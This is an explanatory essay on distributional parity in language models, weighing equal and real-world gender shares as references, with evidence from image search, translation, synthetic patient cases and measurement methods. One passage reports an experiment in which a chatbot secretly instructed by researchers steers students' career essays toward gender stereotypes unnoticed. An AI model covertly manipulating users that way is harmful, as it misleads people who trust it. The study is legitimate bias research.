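Distributional parity describes a model's replies to the same request sent many times, by one person or by many, so no single reply can meet or violate it. If the target for dental assistants is 92% women, for example, one story about a dental assistant can't show whether the model matches it. *Who Should Be Generated?* adds that an invented character has no true gender for the model to get wrong.

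Unlike most rules about what a chatbot may write, distributional parity applies to a model's outputs as a group. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) distinguishes instance harms, which a single output can cause, from distributional harms, which appear only in the aggregate. A slur is an instance harm. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless, but a model may cause a distributional harm if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender when nothing in the context calls for it.

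A model can therefore follow a rule in every reply and still be biased overall. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) uses the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with a rule against stereotypes. Sparrow could obey the rule by never claiming that women make bad scientists, yet rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. The paper also cites earlier research in which reducing instance harms, such as toxic language, made distributional harms worse.

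Scoring replies one at a time can push a model away from the reference. In the labour table, 92% of dental assistants are women. With that table as the reference, a single story about a female dental assistant counts as 100% women and has a mean absolute error of 0.08, while a story about a male one has an error of 0.92. A model that matches the table exactly therefore has an average error of 0.15 per story, but a model that never writes about a man scores better, with an error of 0.08. With an equal reference, every story has an error of 0.50 whatever the character's gender, so the score gives no guidance.

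The formal theory in *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) therefore puts the requirement on the distribution itself. At each step, a generator produces a probability distribution over possible outputs rather than a single output. The probability of each group must stay close to that group's share of the distinct examples in the training data so far. If the data contain equal numbers of cats, dogs and rabbits, a generator that produces only cats fails, even if every cat is a valid new example. The reference is the training data, which may not match an equal split or the labour market. Peale and colleagues prove that, under one strict standard of success, this requirement can make an otherwise achievable task impossible, even with only two groups.

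Testing distributional parity requires repeating the same request many times. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* gives the example of asking 100 times for a story about a nurse in the UK. Chen and colleagues used 75 separate conversations per occupation with each model, and van der Linden and colleagues also kept their requests separate. Within a single conversation, a model that had just written about three women might write about a man next to balance them, and the count would not reflect what a new user gets.

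A user who sees one reply learns very little about the model. A model that always writes about women will make a dental assistant female every time, one that matches the labour table will do so 92% of the time, and one with an equal split will do so 50% of the time. After five stories about women in a row, the user can be fairly confident that the model does not have an equal split, since the chance of such a run would be only 3%. Telling the other two models apart can take much longer, because the chance that a model matching the labour table writes only about women falls below 5% only after 36 stories. A single story about a man would rule out the model that always writes about women.

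Distributional parity guarantees nothing to a user who asks for only one story. If the story is about a dental assistant, the user has an 8% chance of reading about a man with the real-world reference and a 50% chance with the equal reference. The choice of reference does affect what readers see as a group. If a million people each ask for one story, about 80,000 of them will read about a man in the first case and about 500,000 in the second. But if a teacher generates one story for a whole class, all the pupils read the same story, and the model's balance over its other replies makes no difference to them.

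Some outputs do not reveal a gender. For example, a story may be in the first person, or the character may have a name that both women and men use. *Who Should Be Generated?* calculates the shares only from outputs that state the attribute, and reports separately how many do. Without that count, a model that mentions a gender in 10 stories out of 100 looks the same as one that mentions it in all 100, if the proportions match.

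Counting women and men also does not measure how a model describes them. Wang and colleagues cite research on AI-written reference letters, in which male candidates were more likely to be described with words such as "leadership" and "ability", and female candidates with words such as "communal". A model could match any reference distribution of women and men exactly and still write such letters.

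## The case for equal shares as the reference

Under the equal reference, half of the people a model writes about in every occupation should be women, whatever the labour market looks like. The argument for this target has three premises:

1. A prompt that names only an occupation gives no information about a particular person's gender.
2. Repeated depictions shape what readers believe about who does a job and who could do it.
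3. A developer who can choose the mix should not reinforce an unequal one.

### What an occupation reveals about gender

The first premise is false as a claim about probability. The US workforce has about 0.9 women for every man, while among dental assistants there are 11.5 women for every man. Learning that someone is a dental assistant therefore multiplies the odds that they are a woman by about 13. People know a good deal about these differences. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked people in the United States to estimate the share of women in various occupations. The labour statistics accounted for about 72% of the variation in their answers.

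Defenders of equal shares can reply that someone who asks for a story is not asking the model to guess a character's gender. An invented character has no true gender, so no statistic can make the model's choice correct.

This reply supports only the weaker premise that the prompt leaves the gender open. A developer who is free to choose could choose the proportions in the labour table instead. A language model can also leave gender out. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online images amplify gender bias* that "The doctor administered the test" does not reveal the doctor's gender, whereas a picture of a doctor usually does. The case for an even split therefore depends on how depictions affect readers.

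### Three models of representation

Much of the evidence about readers comes from research on image search. In 2013, Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google image results for 96 occupations, and three online workers labelled the gender of the people in each image. They analysed the 45 occupations with suitable images and reliable labels. An occupation with equal numbers of women and men would have about 45% women in its image results. Some gaps were much larger. Women made up 11% of the people in image results for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO* (2015). In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 2020 workforce data and found little improvement. An evenly split occupation would have about 42% women in its images.

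Kay and colleagues described three models that a search engine could follow, applied here to dental assistants:

| Model | Women in the images | Likely effects |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | more than 92% | Users may rate the results higher, but their beliefs about the job may become less accurate. |
| Reality | 92% | Users notice little change, and their beliefs may become more accurate. |
| Balanced | 50%, or closer to 50% than in reality | Users may rate the results lower at first, but may come to see the job as less gendered. |

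The predictions about ratings come from an experiment in which participants saw eight images for an occupation, picked one for a business presentation and rated the set. They preferred images and sets that matched the gender of most people in the job. Kay and colleagues did not recommend any of the three models.

The reality model corresponds to the real-world reference. The balanced model is broader than the equal reference because it includes any mix that is closer to equal than the actual workforce is. Van der Linden and colleagues, who extended the scheme to five patterns, call this broader pattern "stereotype reduction".

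### How far images shift beliefs

Kay and colleagues also tested whether the mix of images changes what people believe. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation, waited two weeks, looked at a set of images with a manipulated gender mix and then estimated the share again. The results fitted this equation:

new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × old estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the images

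For someone who believes that 90% of dental assistants are women, the equation predicts a new estimate of 86% after seeing images with 92% women and 83% after seeing an evenly split set. Switching from the real-world reference to the equal one would therefore lower this person's estimate by about three points. Even replacing all-male images with all-female ones would raise it by only seven.

Effects are larger when people know nothing about the job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 people image results for four obscure occupations: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. Some sets were 90% men and others were evenly split. Asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job, participants answered "a woman" 31% of the time after the mostly male sets and 58% after the even ones. The even sets also made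 participants about 24 percentage points more likely to hire the female candidate over the male one.

Most of this difference came from the even sets. Participants already tended to assume the worker was a man, and mostly male images did not significantly change their answers. In a follow-up with 137 people, mostly male images did strengthen this assumption, while sets with 70% women moved answers about three times as far in the other direction.

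Someone who has never heard of a peruker (a wigmaker) can judge only from the images, so "a man" is a sensible answer after they have seen nine men and one woman. Readers know far more about nurses and engineers, so the small effect that Kay and colleagues found is probably a better guide to familiar jobs.

Guilbeault and colleagues tested text as well as images, which makes their experiment more relevant to language models. They asked 423 people in the United States to search Google for pictures or written descriptions of occupations and to rate each occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples. People who searched for pictures gave ratings that were on average 0.06 further from zero than the control group's, or 3% of the length of the scale. Searching for text made no significant difference.

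This result doesn't settle the question for AI-written stories. The descriptions that participants found in Google News were far less gendered than the pictures, whereas a story about a nurse will often use "he" or "she" throughout. When participants chose a gendered description, their ratings were on average 0.35 from zero, compared with 0.41 for gendered pictures. But they chose the descriptions themselves, so their existing beliefs may explain part of these ratings.

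There is less evidence about effects on who people think could do a job. Metaxa and colleagues found that the mix of people in search results affected participants' sense of belonging in an occupation, and participants' hiring choices in Vlasceanu and Amodio's study also suggest an effect. None of these experiments exposed people to the same mix for months. Kay and colleagues expect small effects to build up, based on cultivation theory, which holds that long-term exposure to television shapes people's beliefs about the world, but this is still a prediction for search images and AI-written stories.

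### When people write with a model

People also write with language models, whose stereotypes could enter their texts. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, studied 414 people who wrote short stories on their phones, most of them with a keyboard that suggested the next word. Within each story, the suggestions consistently either fitted a stereotype or went against it. Without suggestions, people wrote 6.3 male doctors for every female one. Suggestions of a female doctor cut this ratio to 1.2, and for presidents the ratio fell from 14.7 to 2.4. Stereotyped suggestions had no significant effect compared with writing unaided.

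Even when the keyboard made only female suggestions, men still outnumbered women in these roles because people often overrode it. The mix in a model's output can therefore be very different from the mix in the finished stories. Women made up 26.3% of US detectives in 2023. Baumler and Daumé estimated that if a keyboard suggested women at that rate, only 17.7% of the detectives in the stories would be female, and that it would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time to reach 26.3%. By this estimate, using equal shares as the reference for suggestions would make the share of female detectives in the stories roughly match the labour market.

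Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested a chatbot instead of a keyboard. They asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate based on a biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the graduate's name and pronouns. Some students worked without AI, some used a neutral chatbot, and others used one that the researchers had secretly instructed to steer men and women towards stereotyped careers.

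A classifier then counted "agentic" sentences, which describe a person as independent, goal-directed or successful. The study treated a career as stereotyped if more than 60% of its US workers shared the graduate's gender.

| | No AI | Neutral chatbot | Biased chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic sentences in essays about men | 75% | 68% | 72% |
| Agentic sentences in essays about women | 63% | 64% | 48% |
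| Essays suggesting a stereotyped career | 45% | 39% | 71% |

The gap between essays about men and essays about women in the biased group was 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect. It grew because the essays about women became less agentic, while those about men hardly changed. None of the 42 students in this group reported anything unusual about the suggestions.

The experiment shows that a strong bias can pass from a chatbot into a student's text, but not how much bias an ordinary chatbot passes on, because the researchers deliberately biased this one. The study examined essays, not beliefs, and each group had only around 20 essays about each gender. The neutral chatbot's apparent advantage over writing without AI was not statistically significant.

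### Whether an even split hides exclusion

The third premise is a moral judgement, so experiments alone cannot settle it. One objection is that an even split can hide real exclusion. Women hold about a third of chief executive jobs in the United States, and someone who reads many stories in which half the chief executives are women might conclude that women face no barriers to the job. Van der Linden and colleagues describe two related concerns, "surface fairness", which can obscure deeper disparities, and "diversity washing", which signals inclusivity without reflecting real proportions.

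Defenders of the equal reference can reply that fiction does not report on the labour market, and that a model should still give the true figures to anyone who asks about it. They can add that accurate proportions also carry a risk, noted by van der Linden and colleagues, of making existing inequities seem natural.

Another possible reply, that the effects on beliefs are too small to mislead anyone, also weakens the argument for equal shares. A three-point shift will not make people forget that most dental assistants are women, but if stories barely change beliefs about who does a job, they may barely change beliefs about who could do it.

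Ideally, an even split would change beliefs about who could do a job without distorting beliefs about who does it. Vlasceanu and Amodio's results suggest that these beliefs are hard to separate. They estimated that about two-thirds of the images' effect on hiring choices came through beliefs about whether a man or a woman typically did the job. In an unequal occupation, an even split might therefore achieve much of its benefit by making readers' beliefs about the workforce less accurate. That inaccuracy is the main complaint of people who prefer real-world shares.

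### Equal counts with unequal portrayals

As with the reference letters mentioned earlier, a search page could show equal numbers of women and men and still portray them unequally. Kay and colleagues found that many images of female construction workers were sexualized caricatures, which they named the "sexy construction worker problem". Such images could suggest that women don't belong on a building site. Across occupations, raters also judged people as slightly more professional, competent and trustworthy when their gender matched that of most workers in the job.

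Language models can also portray women and men differently when both appear equally often. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, used ChatGPT to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half with female names and half with male ones. The women were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.92 years less experience, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Hossain and colleagues also used nearly equal numbers of male and female biographies, but the biased chatbot still wrote less agentic essays about women.

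This objection shows that equal counts are not enough, but it does not show that counts should have a different target. A developer can test portrayals separately, and Kay and colleagues proposed combining balanced numbers with equally professional depictions. Balancing counts alone could do harm. For example, a search engine that fills half of its construction results from a pool of sexualized images would spread the caricature further.

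### People who are neither women nor men

A 50/50 split between women and men leaves out non-binary people, as does much of the research. In their 2024 study, Guilbeault and colleagues let people label faces as non-binary but dropped those labels, which made up 2% of judgements. The usual explanation, that labour statistics have only two categories, works for the real-world reference. The equal reference needs no labour data, so its supporters need a different reason for leaving non-binary people out.

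If non-binary people are added as a third category, equal shares would mean a third each, which is far above the non-binary share of the population. A developer could instead reserve a small share, say 2%, and divide the rest evenly between women and men. But choosing that share requires an estimate of how many people are non-binary, so the target would depend on population data, which it was supposed to avoid. This difficulty also suggests that 50/50 seems natural partly because women and men each make up about half of the population.

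Including a non-binary category also affects scoring. If the reference is 49% women, 49% men and 2% non-binary people, a model that never writes a non-binary character has an infinite KL divergence from it. Leaving gender unspecified avoids the problem in some texts, although readers may not know whether a character called "they" is non-binary or someone whose gender the story doesn't mention.

### Exactly half, or only closer to half

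One argument for exactly 50% is that if nothing relevant in a request distinguishes women from men, swapping the two genders should not change the model's probabilities. With two categories, only a 50/50 split meets this condition. But occupations are statistically associated with gender, so the argument also needs the moral premise that the model should ignore this association.

The evidence about readers supports a weaker conclusion. In Kay and colleagues' equation, a ten-point change in the share of women in the images moves beliefs by 0.7 points, whether the share is near 50% or far from it. Vlasceanu and Amodio tested image sets with 10%, 50% and 70% women, and three levels are too few to locate a threshold. The sets with 70% women made participants favour women, so going far past an even split can replace one imbalance with another.

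A developer who only wants less lopsided output could blend the two references, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

blended share = w × 50% + (1 − w) × real-world share

With w = 0.5, the target would be 71% women for dental assistants and about 42% for chief executives. These targets still count as distributional parity and fit Kay and colleagues' balanced model.

However, any blend with w below 1 keeps the occupations in the same order, with a higher share of women among dental assistants than among chief executives. Some current models already write more women overall but keep this stereotyped order. Removing the link between occupation and gender requires the same share in every occupation, and with two categories only 50% favours neither gender. Someone who objects to the link itself therefore has a reason to want exactly half. Concern only about the effects on readers is a reason to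 move towards half, but not necessarily to reach it.

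## The case for real-world shares as the reference

Under the real-world reference, the gender shares among the people a model writes about should match official figures, so 92% of its dental assistants should be women. Supporters argue that readers pick up ideas about who does a job from the people they read about, and that official statistics are the best evidence of who does it. On this view, a model whose output departs from the statistics misinforms its readers, even if every story is plausible.

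Shrestha and Srinivasan think that computer scientists have neglected the psychologists' view of bias, in which a gap that mirrors the real world counts as accurate. They say this view matters in health care, where biological differences between patients make equal output undesirable, for example from a health chatbot. They say it also matters in fact-checking, where a model that follows real trends should be more reliable. They also expect such a model to hallucinate less, meaning it would make fewer false but plausible statements.

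Their experiments did not test any of these benefits. They measured the bias score before and after training and checked that the training had not damaged the models' general abilities. One of these checks, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but they report only that performance on it held steady. The benefit for hallucination and fact-checking is therefore a prediction, and raising the probability of "she" in "___ works as a dental assistant" may have no effect on how a model answers a factual question about dental assistants.

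### Whether a story makes a claim

Someone who writes a story about a nurse called Daniel makes no claim about how many nurses are men. Even a hundred such stories could mislead readers only through what they infer about the nursing workforce, and that depends on what the text is for. A user who asks for 50 typical dental assistants to test a staff survey wants them to reflect the real workforce, while a novelist usually doesn't need characters to do so.

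Research on image search gives the argument some support, since the mix of people in pictures shifts beliefs about who does a job. But Kay and colleagues measured only a small shift. If stories have a similar effect, a model that departs from real-world shares misinforms readers about familiar jobs only slightly.

### Knowing a share and sampling by it

A model can state a statistic correctly and still not write in proportion to it. For example, it might correctly answer that 92% of US dental assistants are women, then make the dental assistant a woman in every story it writes. It can learn the figure from its training text, but it chooses the character's gender separately in each story, and "a woman" is the more likely option every time.

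*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* gives an example of the resulting exaggeration. Women make up 21% of US software developers, but only 8% of the developers that a model generated before any extra training. Including the exact shares in the prompt generally failed to bring the models' output closer to the target, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain the exaggeration.

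Aiming for accuracy about individuals can even make the output more lopsided, just as scoring stories one at a time does. Suppose a translator has to choose "he" or "she" for real dental assistants whose gender the original text leaves out. With the US shares, three simple rules would lead to these mistakes:

| Rule | Women given the wrong pronoun | Men given the wrong pronoun | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
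| always "she" | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| "she" 92% of the time, at random | 8% | 92% | 15% |
| "she" 50% of the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The second rule matches the labour table but makes almost twice as many mistakes as always writing "she". Someone who only wants to be right about as many people as possible should therefore reject the real-world reference. Its advantage is that it represents the group accurately.

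Matching the real-world share of women does little to help the men in the group, who get the wrong pronoun 92% of the time. The share of women in an occupation does not determine any one worker's gender. If the text is about a real person, the translator needs more information or wording that leaves the gender open.

### Copying an unequal world

Official statistics record who does a job but not why. Discrimination may explain part of the gap between the numbers of women and men who are chief executives, for example. Shrestha and Srinivasan acknowledge that training a model towards real-world shares can introduce or preserve social bias. They want developers to justify this target case by case and warn them not to use it to excuse unfair outcomes.

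The objection is strongest if depictions affect who applies for a job or who gets it. Vlasceanu and Amodio's hiring experiment suggests that they can, at least for jobs people know nothing about. The labour statistics would then depend partly on the model. If its stories copy this year's shares and discourage a few women from becoming engineers, next year's statistics will include the result. The model could match the statistics every year while helping to keep the shares where they are.

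Supporters of the real-world reference can reply that describing inequality doesn't mean approving of it, and that people need an accurate picture of a problem to fix it. This reply is less convincing for fiction than for factual answers. Stories in which two-thirds of chief executives are men show readers the gap without its causes, so readers could just as easily conclude that women don't want the job.

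### Which real world

Someone who accepts the argument from accuracy still has to choose which population's shares to use. The US labour table counts people who currently work in an occupation, but three of Shrestha and Srinivasan's six templates are about someone who "wants to become", "applied for the position of" or "started a career as" something. The share of women among applicants and newcomers may differ from the share in the current workforce, which includes people who joined decades ago. Shrestha and Srinivasan use the same reference shares for all six templates.

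Translation adds the choice of a country. Hungarian has a single pronoun, "ő", for both "he" and "she", so a system that translates "ő egy orvos" ("he/she is a doctor") into English usually has to pick a gender. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, ran sentences like this through Google Translate for 742 occupations. They rejected an even split as the benchmark because most occupations are not evenly split, and they defined bias as the amplification of existing segregation. They compared the translations with three references:

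- the 2011 Hungarian census
- US labour statistics for 2011
- a survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults, in which 200 people rated each of 100 occupations on a scale from very masculine to very feminine

Farkas and Németh distinguish two kinds of ideal translator. If women hold 60% of the jobs in an occupation, a probabilistic translator writes "she" 60% of the time. Google Translate was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same pronoun for the same sentence. The best that a deterministic translator can do is to use the majority's pronoun. It then fails to represent the other 40% of workers, which gives it an optimal error (Eₒ) of 40 points. If the system under test writes "he" instead, its error (Eₜ) is 60 points. The bias score is the excess error relative to the optimal error:

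B = (Eₜ − Eₒ) / Eₒ = (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5

For dental assistants in the United States, "he" would score (92 − 8) / 8 = 10.5 and "she" would score zero. A translator that calls every dental assistant "she" therefore counts as unbiased, although its output is 100% women. This benchmark is fair to a system that can give only one answer, but it does not measure distributional parity, because a translator with a perfect score would translate every dental assistant as a woman and every chief executive as a man.

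Google Translate chose the wrong pronoun much more often for occupations where "she" was the right answer:

| Reference | Wrong overall | Wrong where "she" was right | Wrong where "he" was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US statistics | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian survey | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable because the US statistics omit shares for small occupations, leaving 239 categories compared with 485 in the Hungarian census. The effect of using public perception as the reference is clearer, because Farkas and Németh also checked the 100 surveyed occupations against the census. On that list, Google Translate was wrong 30% of the time when judged against the census and 20% when judged against the survey.

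The system looked least biased when it was compared with people's beliefs. Only 20% of respondents said they had rated occupations by the actual proportions of women and men. Most of the others went by the personality traits or physical abilities that a job seemed to require. Shrestha and Srinivasan describe the reality that models should reflect as either factual or perceptual, but the argument from accuracy supports only the factual kind. If perception were the reference, a model could improve its score by repeating stereotypes.

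Farkas and Németh use both countries' statistics because the system may have learned from Hungarian and English texts. The training texts help explain the system's errors, but the accuracy of a translation depends on the person in the sentence. A Hungarian text about a doctor is probably about a doctor in Hungary, even if the reader is American. An English prompt that names no country gives much less evidence of where the person is, so using US figures assumes the person is in the US.

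Job categories also complicate the comparison. The Hungarian census puts dancers and choreographers in one category, which is 58% women. Google Translate wrote "she" for a dancer and "he" for a choreographer, and the second translation was counted as an error, even though the census figure doesn't show whether most choreographers are women.

### Later translation studies

Later studies suggest that the choice of country often matters less than the size of the models' errors. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (Ciora, Iren and Alikhani, 2021) used four commercial systems to translate 1,617 job titles into English from Turkish, which also has a gender-neutral pronoun. Between 1% and 5% of the pronouns in the translations were female. Women made up 32% of the Turkish workforce and 47% of the American one, so the share of female pronouns was far below both. The comparison is rough because the pronoun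 figures are shares of job titles, while the workforce figures are shares of workers.

Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, used an equal and a real-world reference side by side. They had six systems translate 9,805 English texts into French and Greek, where most occupation words take a masculine or feminine form. The real-world shares came from the European Union's labour force survey for 2011 to 2023. Their score divides the gap between the output and the reference by the reference share:

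score = (output share − reference share) / reference share

A score of zero is a perfect match, and a score of 1 means that a form appears twice as often as it should. Google Translate had these scores for masculine forms:

| Target language | Equal reference | Real-world reference |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Greek | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Using real-world shares as the reference lowers the measured bias more for the Greek translations than for the French, because more of the Greek workforce is male. The scores imply a reference share of about 57% men for Greece and 51% for France. By either standard, Google Translate used masculine forms far too often.

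The results for individual occupations were also extreme. On average, the systems used one gender in more than 80% of the texts for 374 of the 436 occupations. Most systems used the masculine for secretaries in French over 80% of the time, although women made up more than 90% of that occupational group in France in 2023. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compare such output to the labour market of decades ago and warn that the gap will grow if the systems don't change as society does.

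A real-world reference needs to be up to date and detailed enough. Pooling 13 years of data hides recent change. The labour figures were less detailed than the texts, so nurses and midwives shared one figure.

The systems' output correlated slightly more with stereotypes than with employment data, in line with Farkas and Németh's result. However, the stereotype ratings came from a study published in 1975, so they may partly reflect the workforce of that time.

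Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, avoided old data and data from elsewhere by comparing translations from Basque with July 2025 figures from the Basque employment service. For translations into Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the local shares, at 0.49. But correlation is a weak test of accuracy, because a system that halved the share of women in every occupation would still have a correlation of 1.

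All the systems that Murillo and colleagues tested favoured masculine forms. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque figures, yet about 85% of the Spanish translations were masculine, judging by the scores. Some of this comes from grammar, since Spanish and French use the masculine as the default when a person's gender is unknown. A masculine form in these languages is therefore weaker evidence than "he" in English that the person is meant to be a man, so it is harder to call the translation factually wrong.

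### Disease prevalence as the best case

The argument from accuracy works better for diseases than for occupations. Under an equal reference, half of the patients a model describes as having preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, would be men. Teaching cases are also meant to show medical students who gets a disease. Copying discrimination is less of a worry too, since differences in disease rates are partly biological.

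Models do follow the absolute rules. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the sex ratios in synthetic health records from seven models with real ratios for 20 diseases. Five of the models differed significantly from the real ratios for 17 or 18 diseases, but they got preeclampsia and prostate cancer right. A simple rule gives the correct sex in every record of a disease that affects only one sex, but a disease that affects both requires the right proportion across many records.

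Heart disease shows how large the errors can be. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 15,000 short cases covering 15 conditions. These are some of the results:

| Condition | Model | Men in the cases | Men among US patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart failure | GPT-4 | 90% | about 50% |
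| high blood pressure | GPT-4 | 88% | about 49% |
| heart attack | GPT-4o | 93% | about 61% |

GPT-4 wrote too many men for 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o did so for 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and wrote too many women for the other four. These errors don't show which reference is better. Heart failure and high blood pressure affect women and men about equally, so the two references are nearly the same. For heart attacks the references differ by 11 points, but GPT-4o's share of men was 32 points above the higher one.

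*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that reason before they answer do better. The researchers collected 36,000 cases for 18 conditions from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, using prompts that specified a US population. The share of women differed from the real share by more than 20 percentage points for 10 conditions with o3-mini and 12 with DeepSeek-R1. In earlier research, GPT-4 had errors that large for 12 conditions. The two newer models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever sex was more common among real patients.

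DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning offers a possible explanation. In a random sample of 20 cases, Docking and colleagues found that the model chose patients' characteristics with phrases such as "more prevalent in" but never used figures. They suggest that models may write a prototypical patient rather than sample representatively. Each choice is reasonable for a single case, but repeating it a thousand times leaves out less common patients. The sample is too small to establish this explanation, and newer models than those tested are now available.

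A general skew toward men may add to the exaggeration. *Assessing large language model performance related to aging in genetic conditions* (2025) examined 1,692 generated cases. For conditions that mainly affect men, the cases contained between 3.9 and 32 men for every woman. For conditions that mainly affect women, the ratio ranged from an even split to 11 women for every man. Men outnumbered women overall, and leaving out the conditions that mainly affect one sex did not significantly change this.

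The choice of population matters for diseases too. Men are about 49% of people with high blood pressure in the US data but 42.4% in the Chinese data that *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) used. A model that matched the American share would be almost seven points off in China. As with Turkish translation, the actual error was much larger than the gap between populations, since men were 79.2% of the cases from the Chinese model Ernie.

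The reference population also has to be the same kind of group as the people the model generates. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (2025) compared patients generated by language models with the UK census, in which 49% of people are male. GPT-3.5 made 64.7% of its patients male, and a GPT-4 model made 92.8% male. But the census counts residents, and people who seek medical care may have a different gender mix.

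### Prevalence and the individual patient

Group statistics have limits even in medicine, for example in diagnosis. In a second experiment, Krieger and colleagues took 50 real patient notes, swapped the patient's gender and had GPT-4o list the ten most likely diagnoses 100 times for each version. The correct diagnosis ranked significantly lower for the female version of eight notes and for the male version of three. For a patient with an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, the correct diagnosis had an average rank of 9.1 for the woman and 6.2 for the man.

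Some of these differences could be a sensible use of prevalence. A doctor who knows that a condition is rarer in women would consider it less likely in a woman with the same symptoms. But the patients in the notes had these conditions, so ranking the correct diagnosis lower made the list worse for them. In four of the 11 affected notes, GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman. Krieger and colleagues did not measure whether such lists delay treatment.

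Prevalence figures can also contain the bias they are supposed to correct. According to Krieger and colleagues, doctors are known to mistake women's heart symptoms for anxiety. Statistics based on diagnoses omit the women whose heart disease doctors missed, so a model that matched those statistics exactly would still show too few women with heart disease.

Matching prevalence can also leave gaps in a student's training. If men make up 5% of the patients with a disease, a student who reads 20 representative cases has a 36% chance of never seeing a man with it. Teachers may therefore want men to make up more than 5% of the cases, even though this gives a less accurate picture of who has the disease.

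## What current models produce, measured against both references

Two studies tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and reached opposite conclusions. Shrestha and Srinivasan found that both models link occupations to women and men almost equally, which puts them far from US labour shares. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* repeatedly asked the models for a worker's gender and got answers that were far from equal and much closer to the labour shares. Both studies measured the models before any additional training to reduce bias.

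| Model | KL bias score, equal reference | KL bias score, real-world reference | MAE of answers, equal reference | MAE of answers, real-world reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0008 | 0.118 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The two results conflict even when put on the same scale. An MAE of 0.31 means that the share of women was on average 31 percentage points away from 50%. That corresponds to a KL bias score of at least 0.12, about sixty times the 0.002 in the table. The studies used different lists of occupations, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

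### How averaging over tokens flattens the shares

The likely cause is how Shrestha and Srinivasan measured autoregressive models. They took sentence loss as a measure of association from *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023), which tested whether models use the pronouns a person has asked for. *MISGENDERED* put each candidate pronoun into a sentence and picked the version with the lowest loss. If all versions have the same number of tokens, total and average loss rank them in the same order. But the choice between total and average makes a large difference when a researcher converts the losses into shares, because the shares depend on the size of the gap between losses.

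Shrestha and Srinivasan do not state which of the two they used. They link sentence loss to perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss per token. The Hugging Face library, which the pronoun study used, also returns the average loss by default.

If they did use the average, near-even shares are almost guaranteed, because averaging over tokens pulls the shares towards 50%, as noted earlier. In a nine-token sentence, a gap of 0.1 per token reads as 52/48 instead of 71/29, and larger gaps shrink in the same way:

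| Shares from whole-sentence probabilities (women/men) | Shares from average loss over nine tokens | KL bias score, equal reference |
|---|---|---|
| 71/29 | 52/48 | 0.0006 |
| 92/8 | 57/43 | 0.005 |
| 99/1 | 62/38 | 0.016 |

A model that matched the labour table exactly for dental assistants would look almost balanced. It would score 0.15 against that table instead of zero, so the measure would count a perfect match as a large bias.

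The results for masked models fit this explanation. Shrestha and Srinivasan measured these with the association score, which uses the probability of one word and involves no averaging over a sentence. The table also converts each score against the equal reference into the split that would produce it if every occupation had the same split:

| Model | KL bias score, equal reference | Equivalent split | KL bias score, real-world reference |
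|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.096 | 78/22 | 0.136 |
| BERT-large | 0.076 | 76/24 | 0.076 |
| DistilBERT | 0.032 | 67/33 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.002 | 54/46 | 0.117 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.002 | 54/46 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0009 | 53/47 | 0.118 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0008 | 53/47 | 0.118 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0004 | 52/48 | 0.123 |

The sampled answers and the stories that Chen and colleagues collected contradict another possible reading of the table, that newer models are less biased. Llama 3.2 3B has the most even score in the table, yet in the median occupation, fewer than 20% of the characters in its stories were men. Shrestha and Srinivasan's conclusion that these models show no bias under the equal reference does not describe what the models write.

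### What a coin flip would score

The scores against the real-world reference have a related problem. A model with exactly even shares scores 0.21 for dental assistants, 0.04 for an occupation that is 30% women, and zero for one that is half women, so its average depends only on which occupations are in the test. Llama-3.2-3B is so close to even that its score of 0.123 must be near what an exactly even model would get on the same 45 occupations.

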